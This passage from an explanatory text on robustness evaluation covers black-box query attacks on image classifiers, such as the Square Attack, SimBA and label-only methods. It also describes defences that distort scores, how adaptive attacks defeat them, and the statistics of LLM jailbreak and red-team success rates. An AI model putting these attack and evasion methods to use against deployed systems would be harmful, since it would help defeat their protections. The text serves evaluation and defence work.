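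The estimate is this good because two directions at right angles cover both inputs. In an image, a hundred random directions leave nearly all of the 268,203 dimensions unexplored, so the estimate is rough. A rough estimate is enough for the attack because the attack uses only the sign of each component. It moves every pixel value up or down by a small fixed amount, brings any value that has left the budget back within it, and estimates the gradient again at the new point. Ilyas and colleagues report that this takes between a hundred and a thousand times fewer queries than estimating the gradient pixel by pixel.

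### Searching at random

An attacker can also search without using a gradient, by trying a random change and keeping it if the score moves in the right direction.

SimBA, the method of Guo and colleagues, uses a fixed list of perpendicular directions. It picks one at random and adds a small step in that direction to the image. If the score of the correct class drops, SimBA keeps the step. Otherwise it tries subtracting the step, and if that doesn't lower the score either, it discards the direction. An update takes between 1.4 and 1.5 queries on average, because the first try often works. Since the steps are all perpendicular, $T$ steps of length $\epsilon$ produce a change no longer than $\sqrt{T}\,\epsilon$. The evaluator therefore knows in advance that 1,000 steps of length 0.2 will produce a change no longer than about 6.3.

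The choice of directions affects how many queries an attack needs. A direction can be a single pixel value or a smooth wave of light and dark across the whole picture. Guo and colleagues found that 98% of the waves lowered the score when either added or subtracted, compared with 73% of single values. Attacks using waves needed a median of 582 queries to make ResNet-50, a common image classifier, fail. Attacks using single values needed a median of 944 but eventually succeeded on slightly more images.

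Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, see two weaknesses in SimBA. It adds only small changes, and it can't undo a bad one later. Their own method spends nearly the full budget from the first query on, and it may overwrite any part of the image again. For a budget that limits each pixel value, it runs as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, choosing at random for each stripe and colour whether to add or subtract $\epsilon$.
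2. Choose a square at a random position. On an image 299 pixels wide the first squares have sides of 67 pixels, and later ones are smaller.
3. Replace the change inside the square with $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, picking one sign at random for each colour.
4. Query the model and compute the margin. If it is lower than the best so far, keep the new square. Otherwise restore the old image.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the margin is negative or the queries run out.

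For the example classifier, a version of the attack has only two inputs to switch between $+0.35$ and $-0.35$. It starts by raising both, at (0.85, 0.65), where A scores 0.870. Switching $x_2$ raises the score to 0.931, so the attack rejects that change. Switching $x_1$ instead leads to (0.15, 0.65), where the score is again 0.450, and the attack ends after three queries. The score changes are large enough that rounding to two decimals would not have affected the result.

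Square patches work well against convolutional networks, the standard design for images at the time, because the first layer scans the picture with small square filters. A square patch completely fills more of these filters than any other shape of the same area. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the choice of squares on ResNet-50, changing the same number of pixels in each version of the attack. The attack took 401 queries on average when the pixels were scattered and each had its own sign, 153 when they were grouped into squares, and 73 when each square also had a single sign per colour.

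With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and at most 10,000 queries for each of 1,000 ImageNet images, their untargeted attack had these results in 2019:

| Model | Failed attacks | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |

The median of 1 for VGG-16 means that the opening stripes alone caused an error on at least half of the images. The scores gave the attack no advantage on those images, because the label in the first response already showed the error. Scores help with the remaining images, where the first attempt fails and the search uses them to choose what to try next.

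Average query counts can mislead because they usually leave out the images on which the attack failed. In a test on Inception-v3 with a limit on the total length of the perturbation, the Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries and SimBA 651. But SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images and the Square Attack on only 7.1%, so the Square Attack's average included difficult images that SimBA's did not. On the images where both of these attacks and a third one succeeded, the Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647.

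### Searching with labels only

An attacker without scores can guess which way to move each input. On the example classifier, only one of the four ways of moving both inputs by 0.35 flips the label, so guessing takes 2.5 tries on average, fewer than the four queries the method with scores needs. But the number of combinations of directions doubles with each added input. With twenty inputs there are more than a million, and if just one of them worked, guessing would take about half a million tries on average. Measuring twenty slopes and testing the result would take 22 queries.

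Better label-only attacks start from an input that the model already gets wrong, however different it is from the original, and move it closer to the original while keeping the label wrong. *MLA-CoE* (2026) names the Boundary Attack as the first of this kind and describes a later one, HopSkipJumpAttack, which finds the boundary between two labels by binary search and estimates a gradient there.

On the example classifier, such an attack could begin at (0, 1), which has the label B. The midpoint between this point and (0.5, 0.3) has the label A, so the boundary lies in the half nearer to (0, 1). Ten halvings place the boundary near (0.227, 0.682). Just on the B side of it, the labels are now enough to find a direction. Raising $x_1$ or lowering $x_2$ by 0.01 changes the label back to A, while the opposite changes leave it at B. The boundary point is outside the budget, because $x_2$ has moved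 by 0.382, but the direction (−, +) again leads to (0.15, 0.65). The search takes up to 16 queries.

Ilyas and colleagues use labels differently, to build a substitute for the missing score. They add random noise to the current image many times and count how often the label they want appears. With noise of up to 0.35 on each input, the example classifier would label 1.4% of the noisy copies B at (0.5, 0.3) and 12.2% at (0.4, 0.4). Both points are themselves labeled A, but the higher count at the second indicates that it is closer to an error. Each point now needs about a hundred queries instead of one, which helps explain why their label-only attack needed a median of 2.7 million queries.

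Guo and colleagues compare attacks with both kinds of access. The results below are for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, though the figures for the Boundary Attack and Opt-attack come from other papers. The QL-attack is the NES method of Ilyas and colleagues. The last column gives the average Euclidean length of the change.

| Attack | Access | Average queries | Success rate | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
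| Boundary Attack | Label-only | 123,407 | 100% | 5.98 |
| Opt-attack | Label-only | 71,100 | 100% | 6.98 |
| Low-frequency Boundary Attack | Label-only | 30,000 | 100% | 6.34 |
| QL-attack | Scores | 28,174 | 85.4% | 8.27 |
| Bandits | Scores | 5,251 | 80.5% | 5.00 |
| SimBA, single values | Scores | 1,665 | 98.6% | 3.98 |
| SimBA, waves | Scores | 1,283 | 97.8% | 3.06 |

The success rates don't show that labels work better than scores. An attack that starts with a change large enough to produce a wrong label, and then shrinks that change, counts as a success from the start. Its success rate is informative only if the evaluator sets a maximum size for the change and counts the attacks that get below it.

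Guo and colleagues tested two attacks on Google Cloud Vision, counting an attack as successful if it removed the service's top three descriptions of an image. After 5,000 queries per image, SimBA had succeeded on 70% of 50 images and the low-frequency Boundary Attack on 25%. The service charged $1.50 per thousand queries, so each attack cost up to $7.50. At the same price, the 123,407 queries in the first row of the table would cost $185.

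Label-only attacks have improved since then, but they still need far more queries than attacks that use scores. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that the strongest attacks need dozens of queries with scores and thousands with labels. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that label-only attacks commonly need up to tens of thousands. It also notes that these queries closely resemble one another, so the owner of a service may notice them.

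### Newer comparisons

Success rates from different papers are often not comparable, a problem that is a main subject of the survey *Back in Black* by Mahmood and colleagues. The rates depend on the attacker's access, the limits on the size of the change and the number of queries, and whether the attack is targeted. A benchmark avoids some of this problem by running many attacks on the same models. The 2025 version of *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) covers 29 query-based attacks. Among those that use scores, the Square Attack was still the best random-search attack, and SignHunter, which estimates only the sign of each slope, was the best gradient-estimation attack.

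An attack called MCG did better than both. It combines the scores with gradients from a *surrogate*, a separate model whose internals the evaluator can access, to guide its search. The best label-only attack, CISA, also used a surrogate. How much a surrogate helps depends on how closely it resembles the model under test, which an evaluator of a closed model may not know.

In the benchmark, Zheng and colleagues also found that images far from the boundary between two labels took more queries with every kind of attack. Newer designs such as ViT-B/16 took more queries than ResNet-50 or VGG-19. A low average query count may therefore come from an easy set of images as much as from a good attack.

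A 2026 paper on defences supplies current figures for models without any. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, allowed 1,000 queries for each of 1,000 images. The Square Attack succeeded on 99.5% of the ImageNet images with ResNet-50 and 97.9% with ViT-B/16. On CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller images, it succeeded on 99.4% with a smaller network, ResNet-18. (Their actual subject was a defence that alters the scores to mislead the attack.)

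The successful attacks on ResNet-50 took 134 queries on average. Andriushchenko and colleagues needed 73 for the same architecture with the same $\epsilon$, even though they allowed ten times as many queries. The two teams may have used different weights or settings. Query counts depend on the experiment, so a factor of two between papers is weak evidence that one model is more robust than another.

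The ranking of attacks can also change with the kind of change they make. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, moved six older attacks from pixels into the compressed representation inside an image generator. The generator then turns each altered representation into a natural-looking picture. They tested eleven classifiers, which averaged 89.4% accuracy on the original images, and gave every attack the same number of queries. The lower the remaining accuracy, the stronger the attack:

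| Attack | Accuracy after up to 360 queries | Accuracy after up to 720 queries |
|---|---|---|
| ZOsignSGD | 21.3% | 12.1% |
| SignHunter | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| NES | 24.2% | 12.6% |
| Bandits | 26.6% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack | 37.7% | 24.1% |
| SimBA | 79.6% | 70.8% |

The Square Attack came fifth here, although it had outperformed several of these methods on pixels. The best methods changed every value at once. They included NES and ZOsignSGD, a similar method that compares each shifted point with the starting point. Squares probably lose their advantage because filters do not scan the representation directly, as they would an image. An evaluator who limits the attack in an unusual way should therefore try several methods, not just the one that performs best on standard benchmarks.

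The same experiment included a label-only comparison on ResNet-50. ZOsignSGD reduced accuracy to 20.8% with 360 queries and 10.3% with 720. HopSkipJumpAttack, working in the experiment's image generator, reduced accuracy to 37.9% with 360 queries but only to 45.2% with 7,200.

The extra queries had brought the attack's images closer to the originals, and so closer to the boundary. When the team saved the images as ordinary files, many went back to the correct label, because saving rounds each colour value to one of 256 levels. An evaluator should therefore query the model with the saved file before counting a success. A clearly negative margin makes this reversal less likely, but an evaluator needs the scores to measure the margin.

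### Compared with white-box attacks

A white-box attack computes the true gradient instead of estimating it. This hardly affects the success rate on ordinary image classifiers, because white-box and black-box attacks both succeed almost every time. The success rates differ more on models trained on attacked images to make them robust.

*RobustBlack* (2024) attacked four such models with the Square Attack and with AutoAttack, a standard collection that combines white-box attacks with the Square Attack itself:

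| Model | AutoAttack success rate | Square Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.0% | 8.9% |
| Swin-B | 27.1% | 8.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 26.0% | 8.6% |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 8.7% |

The Square Attack found roughly a third as many model failures. An evaluator with only scores could have accurately reported that 91% of attacks on ConvNeXt-B failed, but the model would have looked much safer than it was. The scores can't reveal this gap, because a model that resists an estimated gradient may look the same from outside as one that resists the true gradient.

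White-box attacks can also miss errors. Some networks have gradients that are almost zero or point in useless directions even though errors lie nearby, a condition called *gradient masking*. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested such networks on handwritten digits, limiting the Euclidean length of each change to 2.5. A white-box attack that followed the gradient from 100 different starting points reduced accuracy to 36.0%, while a single run of the Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%. The Square Attack uses random search, which does not depend on the gradient at any one point, so a near-zero gradient need not stop it.

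Evaluators with full access therefore often run both white-box and score-based attacks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), which studies how to make image classifiers more robust, used two white-box attacks and the Square Attack.

### What a success proves

A successful attack proves that one input, within a stated distance of the original, makes the model fail. Anyone with that input and access to the same model can confirm the failure with one query. Whether the evaluator used gradients, scores or lucky guesses to find the input does not affect the proof, so a success with score access is as conclusive as one with white-box access. Better access matters when the search fails. ZOO's first, untargeted attack found no error for the bagel photograph, but a longer search with finer patterns later made the model label it a piano.

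A successful attack gives little information about how common failures are. In the example classifier, an attack with a budget of 0.35 finds an error within four queries, yet random changes within that budget cause one only 1.4% of the time, or about once in 73. Inception-v3 labels 78% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly, but the Square Attack made it fail on all but 0.3% of its test images by searching for the worst image near each one. The measured success rate also has a margin of error that depends on the number of images tested.

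A successful attack also does not explain why the model failed. The Square Attack builds its pattern from random draws, so another run would end with different squares in different places. Some squares may have lowered the margin only slightly, and the attack never checks whether the error would remain without them. On the example classifier, the attack changed both inputs, and checking whether both changes were needed takes two more queries. Lowering $x_1$ alone by 0.35 gives A a score of 0.537, and raising $x_2$ alone by 0.35 gives it 0.701, so neither change is enough by itself within this budget.

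## Finding out whether the scores mislead the test

An attack can fail even when the model makes errors on inputs close to the original. A search guided by scores works only if the margin shrinks as the search nears an error, and some models return scores that stay flat, vary at random or move the other way. The evaluator then measures a low attack success rate and may conclude that the model is robust. Scores can mislead the search by accident or because the model's owner alters them to stop attacks.

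### Flat and misleading scores

Researchers encountered this problem early in white-box tests, where it is called gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine image-classifier defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradients that attacks could not usefully follow. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the limits on attackers that each defence was designed for.

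They identified three causes. A defence may contain a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. It may add randomness, so that the gradient changes each time it is computed. Or it may run a network so many times in a row that the gradient shrinks towards zero or becomes extremely large.

Suppose the example classifier rounded both inputs to one decimal before using them. At (0.5, 0.3), raising either input by 0.01 would leave the score at 0.7685, so the true gradient and any estimate from small steps would be zero. Moving to (0.1, 0.7) would still change the label to B. With white-box access, an attacker can run the defence as usual but compute the gradient as if the rounding were absent, as Athalye and colleagues did for such operations. An evaluator with only scores can't do that, but can take longer steps.

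Scores can also stop changing visibly when softmax pushes them close to 0 or 1. If the example classifier multiplied its logit by 20, the logit at (0.5, 0.3) would be 24, and an interface with six decimals would return 1.000000 for A both before and after $x_1$ was raised by 0.01. Every label would be the same as without the multiplication, so the errors would be just as close. The log-probability of B would still show which way to move, since it would fall from −24.0 to −24.6, so an evaluator who can get log-probabilities should use them. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) includes a white-box attack that rescales the logits for much the same reason.

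### Three defences that alter the scores

An owner can also change the scores after the classifier produces them, without changing the classifier itself. This is called post-processing. The three defences below keep the top label, so they don't change the classifier's accuracy or which inputs it gets wrong. They change the *logit margin*, the gap between the two highest logits. For the example classifier, this margin is 1.2 at (0.5, 0.3).

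Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, reverse the trend that an attack follows. Their defence, AAA for short, divides the possible logit margins into intervals 6 wide and reflects each margin about the middle of its interval. A true margin between 0 and 6 is replaced by 6 minus itself, so 1.2 becomes 4.8 and the score for A becomes 0.9918. Raising $x_1$ by 0.01 now lowers the score to 0.9916, and raising $x_2$ by 0.01 lifts it to 0.9919. Both changes have the wrong sign, so the attack would walk away from the error. (The calculation leaves out a second part of AAA, which steers the top score towards a calibrated value.)

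Chen and colleagues tested AAA on a WideResNet-28 that classifies small CIFAR-10 images. After the Square Attack had made 2,500 queries per image, accuracy was 0.09% for the undefended model and 80.59% for the defended one. Among images the model had initially labelled correctly, the defence reduced attack success from 99.9% to 15%. It also reduced the expected calibration error from 0.035 to 0.025. Calibration compares averages over many inputs, while an attack compares neighbouring inputs, so a model can pass a calibration check and still mislead an attack.

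*Random Logit Scaling*, published in July 2026, multiplies all the logits by a new random number at every query. The example classifier's score for A is 0.646 if the number is 0.5 and 0.917 if it is 2, but the label is A both times. The attack has to detect a difference of about 0.005 between two queries, but here the random number alone changes the score by 0.271.

The factors in the published tests range more widely, from 0.5 to 10 or from 0.5 to 1,000. With the wider range, over 99% of the responses at (0.5, 0.3) would give A a score above 0.9999, so the scores are saturated as well as random. The Square Attack's success rate against a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images, with up to 10,000 queries, fell from 100% to 59.9% with the narrower range and to 43.1% with the wider one. Unlike AAA, this defence made calibration worse, raising the expected calibration error from 0.027 to between 0.040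 and 0.045 on average.

*Dashed Line Defense*, from February 2026, mixes true and false trends. For a true logit margin $L$ between 0 and 6, it returns one of two values:

$$1.8 + 0.7L \quad \text{or} \quad 1.8 - 0.3L$$

The first formula's output increases with the true margin $L$, and the second's decreases. The defence switches between them at intervals of 0.12 in $L$. At the example point, $L = 1.2$ falls under the second formula, which returns 1.440. Raising $x_2$ by 0.01 reduces the true margin to 1.19 but increases the returned margin to 1.443. Raising $x_1$ by 0.01 increases the true margin to 1.23, which falls under the first formula and returns 2.661. The attack would therefore lower both inputs. With a budget of 0.35, that leads to (0.15, −0.05), where the label is still A.

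On a WideResNet-50 and 1,000 ImageNet images, this defence cut the Square Attack's success from 98.4% to 27.7% with 2,500 queries per image.

### Attacks that allow for the defence

All of these figures come from attacks that treat the scores as accurate. Chen and colleagues expected attackers to notice the reversal and search in the opposite direction, so they made a second version of AAA in which the returned margin follows a sine wave and its trend is true in some ranges and false in others. With 100 queries per image, searching in the opposite direction reduced accuracy from 81.4% to 57.3% under the first version, but only from 78.3% to 76.4% under the sine version.

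Both 2026 papers then got past the sine version in the same way, with an attack that lowers the margin until it gets stuck, raises it until it gets stuck again, and keeps alternating. In *Random Logit Scaling*, the attack switches after ten failed tries in a row, which raised its success against the sine version from 45.8% to 81.4%. Successful attacks needed 2,946 queries on average instead of 115, which probably explains why tests with 100 queries had missed the weakness.

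*Dashed Line Defense* compares several modified attacks on the same WideResNet-50. The table gives the success rates, with AAA in both versions:

| Version of the Square Attack | No defence | AAA, first version | AAA, sine version | Dashed line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4% | 26.6% | 47.6% | 27.7% |
| Switches direction when stuck | 94.1% | 77.8% | 63.2% | 28.1% |
| Accepts half of all worse steps | 63.6% | 29.2% | 44.2% | 35.2% |
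| Accepts worse steps less and less often | 41.9% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.1% |

The dashed-line defence has the best worst case, in which an attack fools the model on 39.1% of images. But that attack is poor. It fools even the undefended model on only 41.9% of images, so the defence reduced its success by less than three percentage points. An attack designed around the two formulas might do much better, so 39.1% is weak evidence of how well the defence resists attacks.

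Javeri and colleagues published a newer defence of this kind in October 2026. It uses the model's own gradients to choose scores that point attacks in a wrong direction, and it always gives the same scores for the same input. They tested it on ViT-B/16 with one attack that averages ten responses and another that switches direction, and took the higher success rate, 30.1%, as the worst case. Averaging doesn't help the first attack because the ten responses are identical, and it wastes nine of every ten queries. The ordinary Square Attack had succeeded on 33.8% of images with the same model, apparently under the same limits. An evaluator should count an input as vulnerable if any attack succeeds on it, including the unmodified attack.

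### A checking procedure

The checks below start with the cheapest, and the best inputs to use are ones on which the attack failed.

The evaluator can start by sending one input twenty times. If the scores vary much more than ordinary server noise would explain, something is adding randomness. With precise scores for three or more classes, the evaluator can also test for random scaling by checking whether the gaps between logits change while the ratio of those gaps stays the same. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 have a gap of 1 between the first two and 2 between the first and last, and multiplying all three logits by the same factor leaves the ratio at one half. An attack could then try to reduce this ratio instead of the margin.

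Repeated queries also defeat a randomised variant of the dashed-line defence, which picks one of its two formulas at random. The attacker repeats a query until two different margins appear and keeps the larger, which always follows the true trend. *Dashed Line Defense* gives an average of five queries when the two formulas are equally likely, but the correct figure is three. Identical responses do not rule out a defence, because AAA and the standard dashed-line defence return the same scores every time.

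Next, the evaluator can scan the scores along a straight line from the input to another input with a different label. Long stretches at exactly 1.000 suggest saturation or rounding. The scores are most informative where the label changes, a point the evaluator can find by repeatedly halving the interval. If the service chooses the label with the highest score, the top two classes tie there, so the margin should shrink to zero. For the example classifier, the score for A should be close to 0.5. According to the formulas, the first version of AAA would return about 0.998 just before the change and the dashed-line defence 0.858, and both would then drop suddenly. Such a jump is strong evidence that the scores are misleading. The sine version of AAA would pass this test but produce regular waves elsewhere on the line. Waves are weaker evidence, since an ordinary model's scores can also rise and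 fall.

If the responses vary, a tester can rerun the attack on averages of repeated responses. A higher success rate means that randomness was hiding errors. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) proposed adding noise to every input before it reaches the model, which can occasionally change the label too. When *Random Logit Scaling* tested that defence on ResNet-18, averaging ten responses raised the attack's success rate from 56.8% to 82.7%. Against random logit scaling with factors up to 1,000, the same averaging raised it only from 36.3% to 42.5%.

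A small gain from averaging does not show that the classifier is robust. With factors between 0.5 and 10, raising $x_1$ by 0.01 changes the example classifier's average score by only 0.0014. The evaluator would need about 24,000 responses at each of the two points before this difference reached twice its standard error. Raising $x_1$ by 0.1 reduces this number to about 300. Longer steps also help against input noise, but they can cause more failures. Qin and colleagues found that NES failed on 22.8% of ImageNet images with a step of 0.05, compared with 5.1% with a step of 0.01.

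A label-only attack is the most direct test of post-processing because it ignores the scores. On the example classifier, none of the three defences would change any response that the attack uses. *Random Logit Scaling* describes its method as "not effective against decision-based attacks", another name for label-only attacks. If a label-only attack succeeds on an input where the score-based attack failed, the classifier is fragile there and the score-based search missed it.

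Label-only attacks can also expose masking that white-box tests miss. *RayS* (2020) introduced one that reduced the measured accuracy of several supposedly robust models by up to 28% compared with a standard white-box attack. Label-only attacks need many queries, so an evaluator may have to run them on only a sample of the failures.

An evaluator can also build an attack entirely on a surrogate, using its gradients to create inputs that the surrogate gets wrong, then sending them to the model under test. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, advise using inputs that the surrogate gets wrong with high confidence. The attack takes one query per input and doesn't depend on the tested model's scores, but if it fails, that may only mean that the two models differ.

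A final check is to enlarge the perturbation budget until the model should be certain to fail. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attack turn every image the same plain grey. The model has to give identical images the same label, so it can't be right about all of them. An attack that still fails on many images at that budget is not searching properly, and its results at smaller budgets are unreliable too. The success rate should also never drop as the budget grows. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* reports this pattern for its own models, whose accuracy under a white-box attack fell steadily to zero.

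Passing every check does not prove that a model is free of masking. Carlini and colleagues warn that some completely ineffective defences would probably satisfy their whole checklist, which includes most of these tests. Athalye and colleagues had listed five warning signs of masking, one of which is that random sampling finds errors where gradient attacks find none. Other researchers came to treat the absence of all five signs as sufficient evidence that there was no masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs do not cover every case of masking, so their absence cannot rule it out.

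### A resistant service or a robust classifier

Post-processing can make a service resist the Square Attack without making its classifier more robust. Resistance to the Square Attack concerns one attack through one interface, with a stated budget and number of queries, whereas robustness means that no error exists within the budget, however anyone looks for it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that AAA does not improve worst-case robustness or protect against label-only attacks or attacks built on other models.

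The first claim is the relevant one when attackers can reach the model only through the service, as with a company's spam filter whose weights are secret, and the owner wants to know how many queries an attack would take. The sine version of AAA raised the average number of queries for a successful attack about 26-fold, from 115 on the undefended model to 2,946 with direction switching. That could be enough protection for a service that blocks suspicious accounts after a few hundred queries.

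Researchers disagree about how much such a test should assume the attacker knows. Chen and colleagues argue that real attackers do not know which defence they face, and that finding out would take many queries and much manual work. Carlini and colleagues think it unreasonable to assume that a defence will stay secret. The later results favour Carlini and colleagues, because an attacker can switch direction whenever the search gets stuck, even without knowing why.

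The second claim matters when the weights may leak, when the classifier will also run outside the service, or when harmful inputs can arise without an attacker. Carlini and colleagues contrast a spam detector with the vision system of a self-driving car, where the aim is to measure the worst case. To measure it, the evaluator should either ask the owner to switch off the post-processing or use attacks that don't rely on the scores. In the WideResNet-28 test, the Square Attack fooled the defended service on 15% of the images it had labelled correctly. It would be wrong to conclude that the classifier is robust on the other 85%, because the same attack fooled it on 99.9% once the post-processing was removed.

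## What success counts and failure-free tests establish

An attack success rate comes from a limited number of test cases, and a different selection would have given a somewhat different rate. If an attack succeeds on 30 of 100 images, its rate over all images of that kind is probably near 30%, and a confidence interval shows how near. The Wilson interval works well for proportions:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

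Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of cases, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 30 successes in 100 cases, the Wilson interval runs from 21.9% to 39.6%. Over many experiments, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. The more familiar formula, $\hat p$ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives a similar interval here, 21.0% to 39.0%, but it is unreliable when the observed rate is near 0% or 100%. For no successes in 100 cases, it gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.7%.

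A success rate measured on a small sample is imprecise. SimBA's 70% success rate on 50 images sent to Google Cloud Vision has a confidence interval from 56% to 81%. Comparing two models whose failures are rare takes far more cases. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, the chance is only 23%.

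### Repeated attempts

A language model draws its responses at random, so an attacker who fails once can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is $1 - (1-p)^N$. A 2% chance per attempt becomes $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or 64%, over 50 attempts.

This calculation is valid for a single case, or for a set of cases that all have the same $p$. It can be badly wrong if $p$ is an average over cases with different chances of success. Suppose the average is still 2%, but half the cases have a 4% chance and the rest have none. Fifty attempts then succeed on 44% of cases. If the attack always succeeds on one case in fifty and never on the others, fifty attempts succeed on 2% of cases, the same as one attempt.

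An evaluator can tell which situation applies by repeating each case. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (Freenor, Alvarez et al., 2025) ran each of 384 attacks 50 times against an application built on GPT-4o. Most of the attacks almost never worked, but a smaller group worked fairly often. Trying each attack once would have estimated the average success rate but would not have revealed this split.

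Larger experiments show how much testing one response per request can miss. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several open models on 313 undisguised harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always generated its highest-scoring token, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. When it generated 10,000 randomly sampled responses to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. The same change raised the rate from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4, so the single-response test did not reveal how much the three models differed.

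A majority verdict over several responses can hide rare harmful ones. If a request produces one harmful response in twenty, a majority rule still counts it as safe. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), one response per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the majority of twenty responses 92.5% of the time, and using three responses raised the agreement to 95%. Three responses may therefore be enough to learn what the model usually does.

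To avoid running thousands of attempts on each case, some researchers extrapolate from fewer. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that success probabilities vary across cases according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of cases with no success in $N$ attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$, where the evaluator estimates $\alpha$ from the number of successes in each case. Suppose 60% of cases have no success after 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.3. Making ten times as many attempts multiplies that share by $10^{-0.3}$, about one half, which leaves 30% of cases with no success and gives a predicted success rate of 70% after 1,000 attempts. In the paper's tests, such predictions missed the true rate by 1.66 percentage points on average,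 compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

Allowing more attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In tests against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes random changes to the text of a request was less successful than a more elaborate one on the first attempt, but overtook it by the fifteenth.

The choice of curve is still open to dispute. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues that success rates do not follow a clean power law in the number of attempts and fits a log-normal distribution instead. Two curves can agree up to 100 attempts and diverge after that, so an extrapolated rate deserves less confidence than a measured one.

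### When two success rates are comparable

Two success rates may not be comparable even if their intervals are narrow. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat each rate as an estimate of a probability that the evaluator should define in advance. For a comparison to be fair, both attacks must pursue the same goals on cases from the same population, with the same number of attempts and the same budget. The judge, the person or program that decides whether a response counts as a success, must also make the same kinds of errors equally often for both attacks.

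One example comes from *jailbreaking*, which means getting a language model to comply with requests its developer trained it to refuse. An earlier study had reported success rates of 89% for a method that varies the sampling settings and 31% for GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to the request. The first method produced 392 responses to each request and kept the most promising one, while GCG was given one response per request. A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

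The number of attempts can account for most of an attack's apparent strength. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without an attack and drew 50 responses to each at temperature 2.0. They counted a request as a success if any response was judged harmful, and the success rate was 83%. An earlier study of 17 jailbreaks, also with about 50 attempts each, had reported 88% for the best one on this model and less than 60% for most. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little, but anyone proposing a new jailbreak should show that it beats repeating the request without an attack.

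A judge's errors can create a difference between models that are equally safe. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failed attempts that it wrongly counts as successes. Take two models with a true rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on one model, the measured rate is 60%. If it has 0.76 and 0.16 on the other, the measured rate is 46%. An evaluator who knows both error rates can undo the bias by subtracting the FPR from the measured rate and dividing by TPR − FPR. For the first model, that gives (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.50.

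Judges can disagree by much more than this. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeated, unaltered requests had a success rate of 100% when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model assessed the answers, and 42% in an informal manual review. Tests of image classifiers largely avoid this problem because the evaluator knows the correct class and can count an attack as successful when the margin is negative.

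The test cases may also not represent the stated goal. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one set of supposedly harmful requests asked for, among other things, tips on using adult dating apps. Of its ten requests about political activities, they judged that complying with only one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. A high success rate on such requests is poor evidence that a model is unsafe.

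### No failures in a thousand tests

When a test finds no failures, the observed rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. If a model fails with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent tests, it passes them all with probability $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, we set this probability to 0.05:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

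By the *rule of three*, no failures in 1,000 tests bounds the failure rate below 0.3%, because a model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. The bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. It is an upper limit, not an estimate, so the result is also consistent with a model that never fails.

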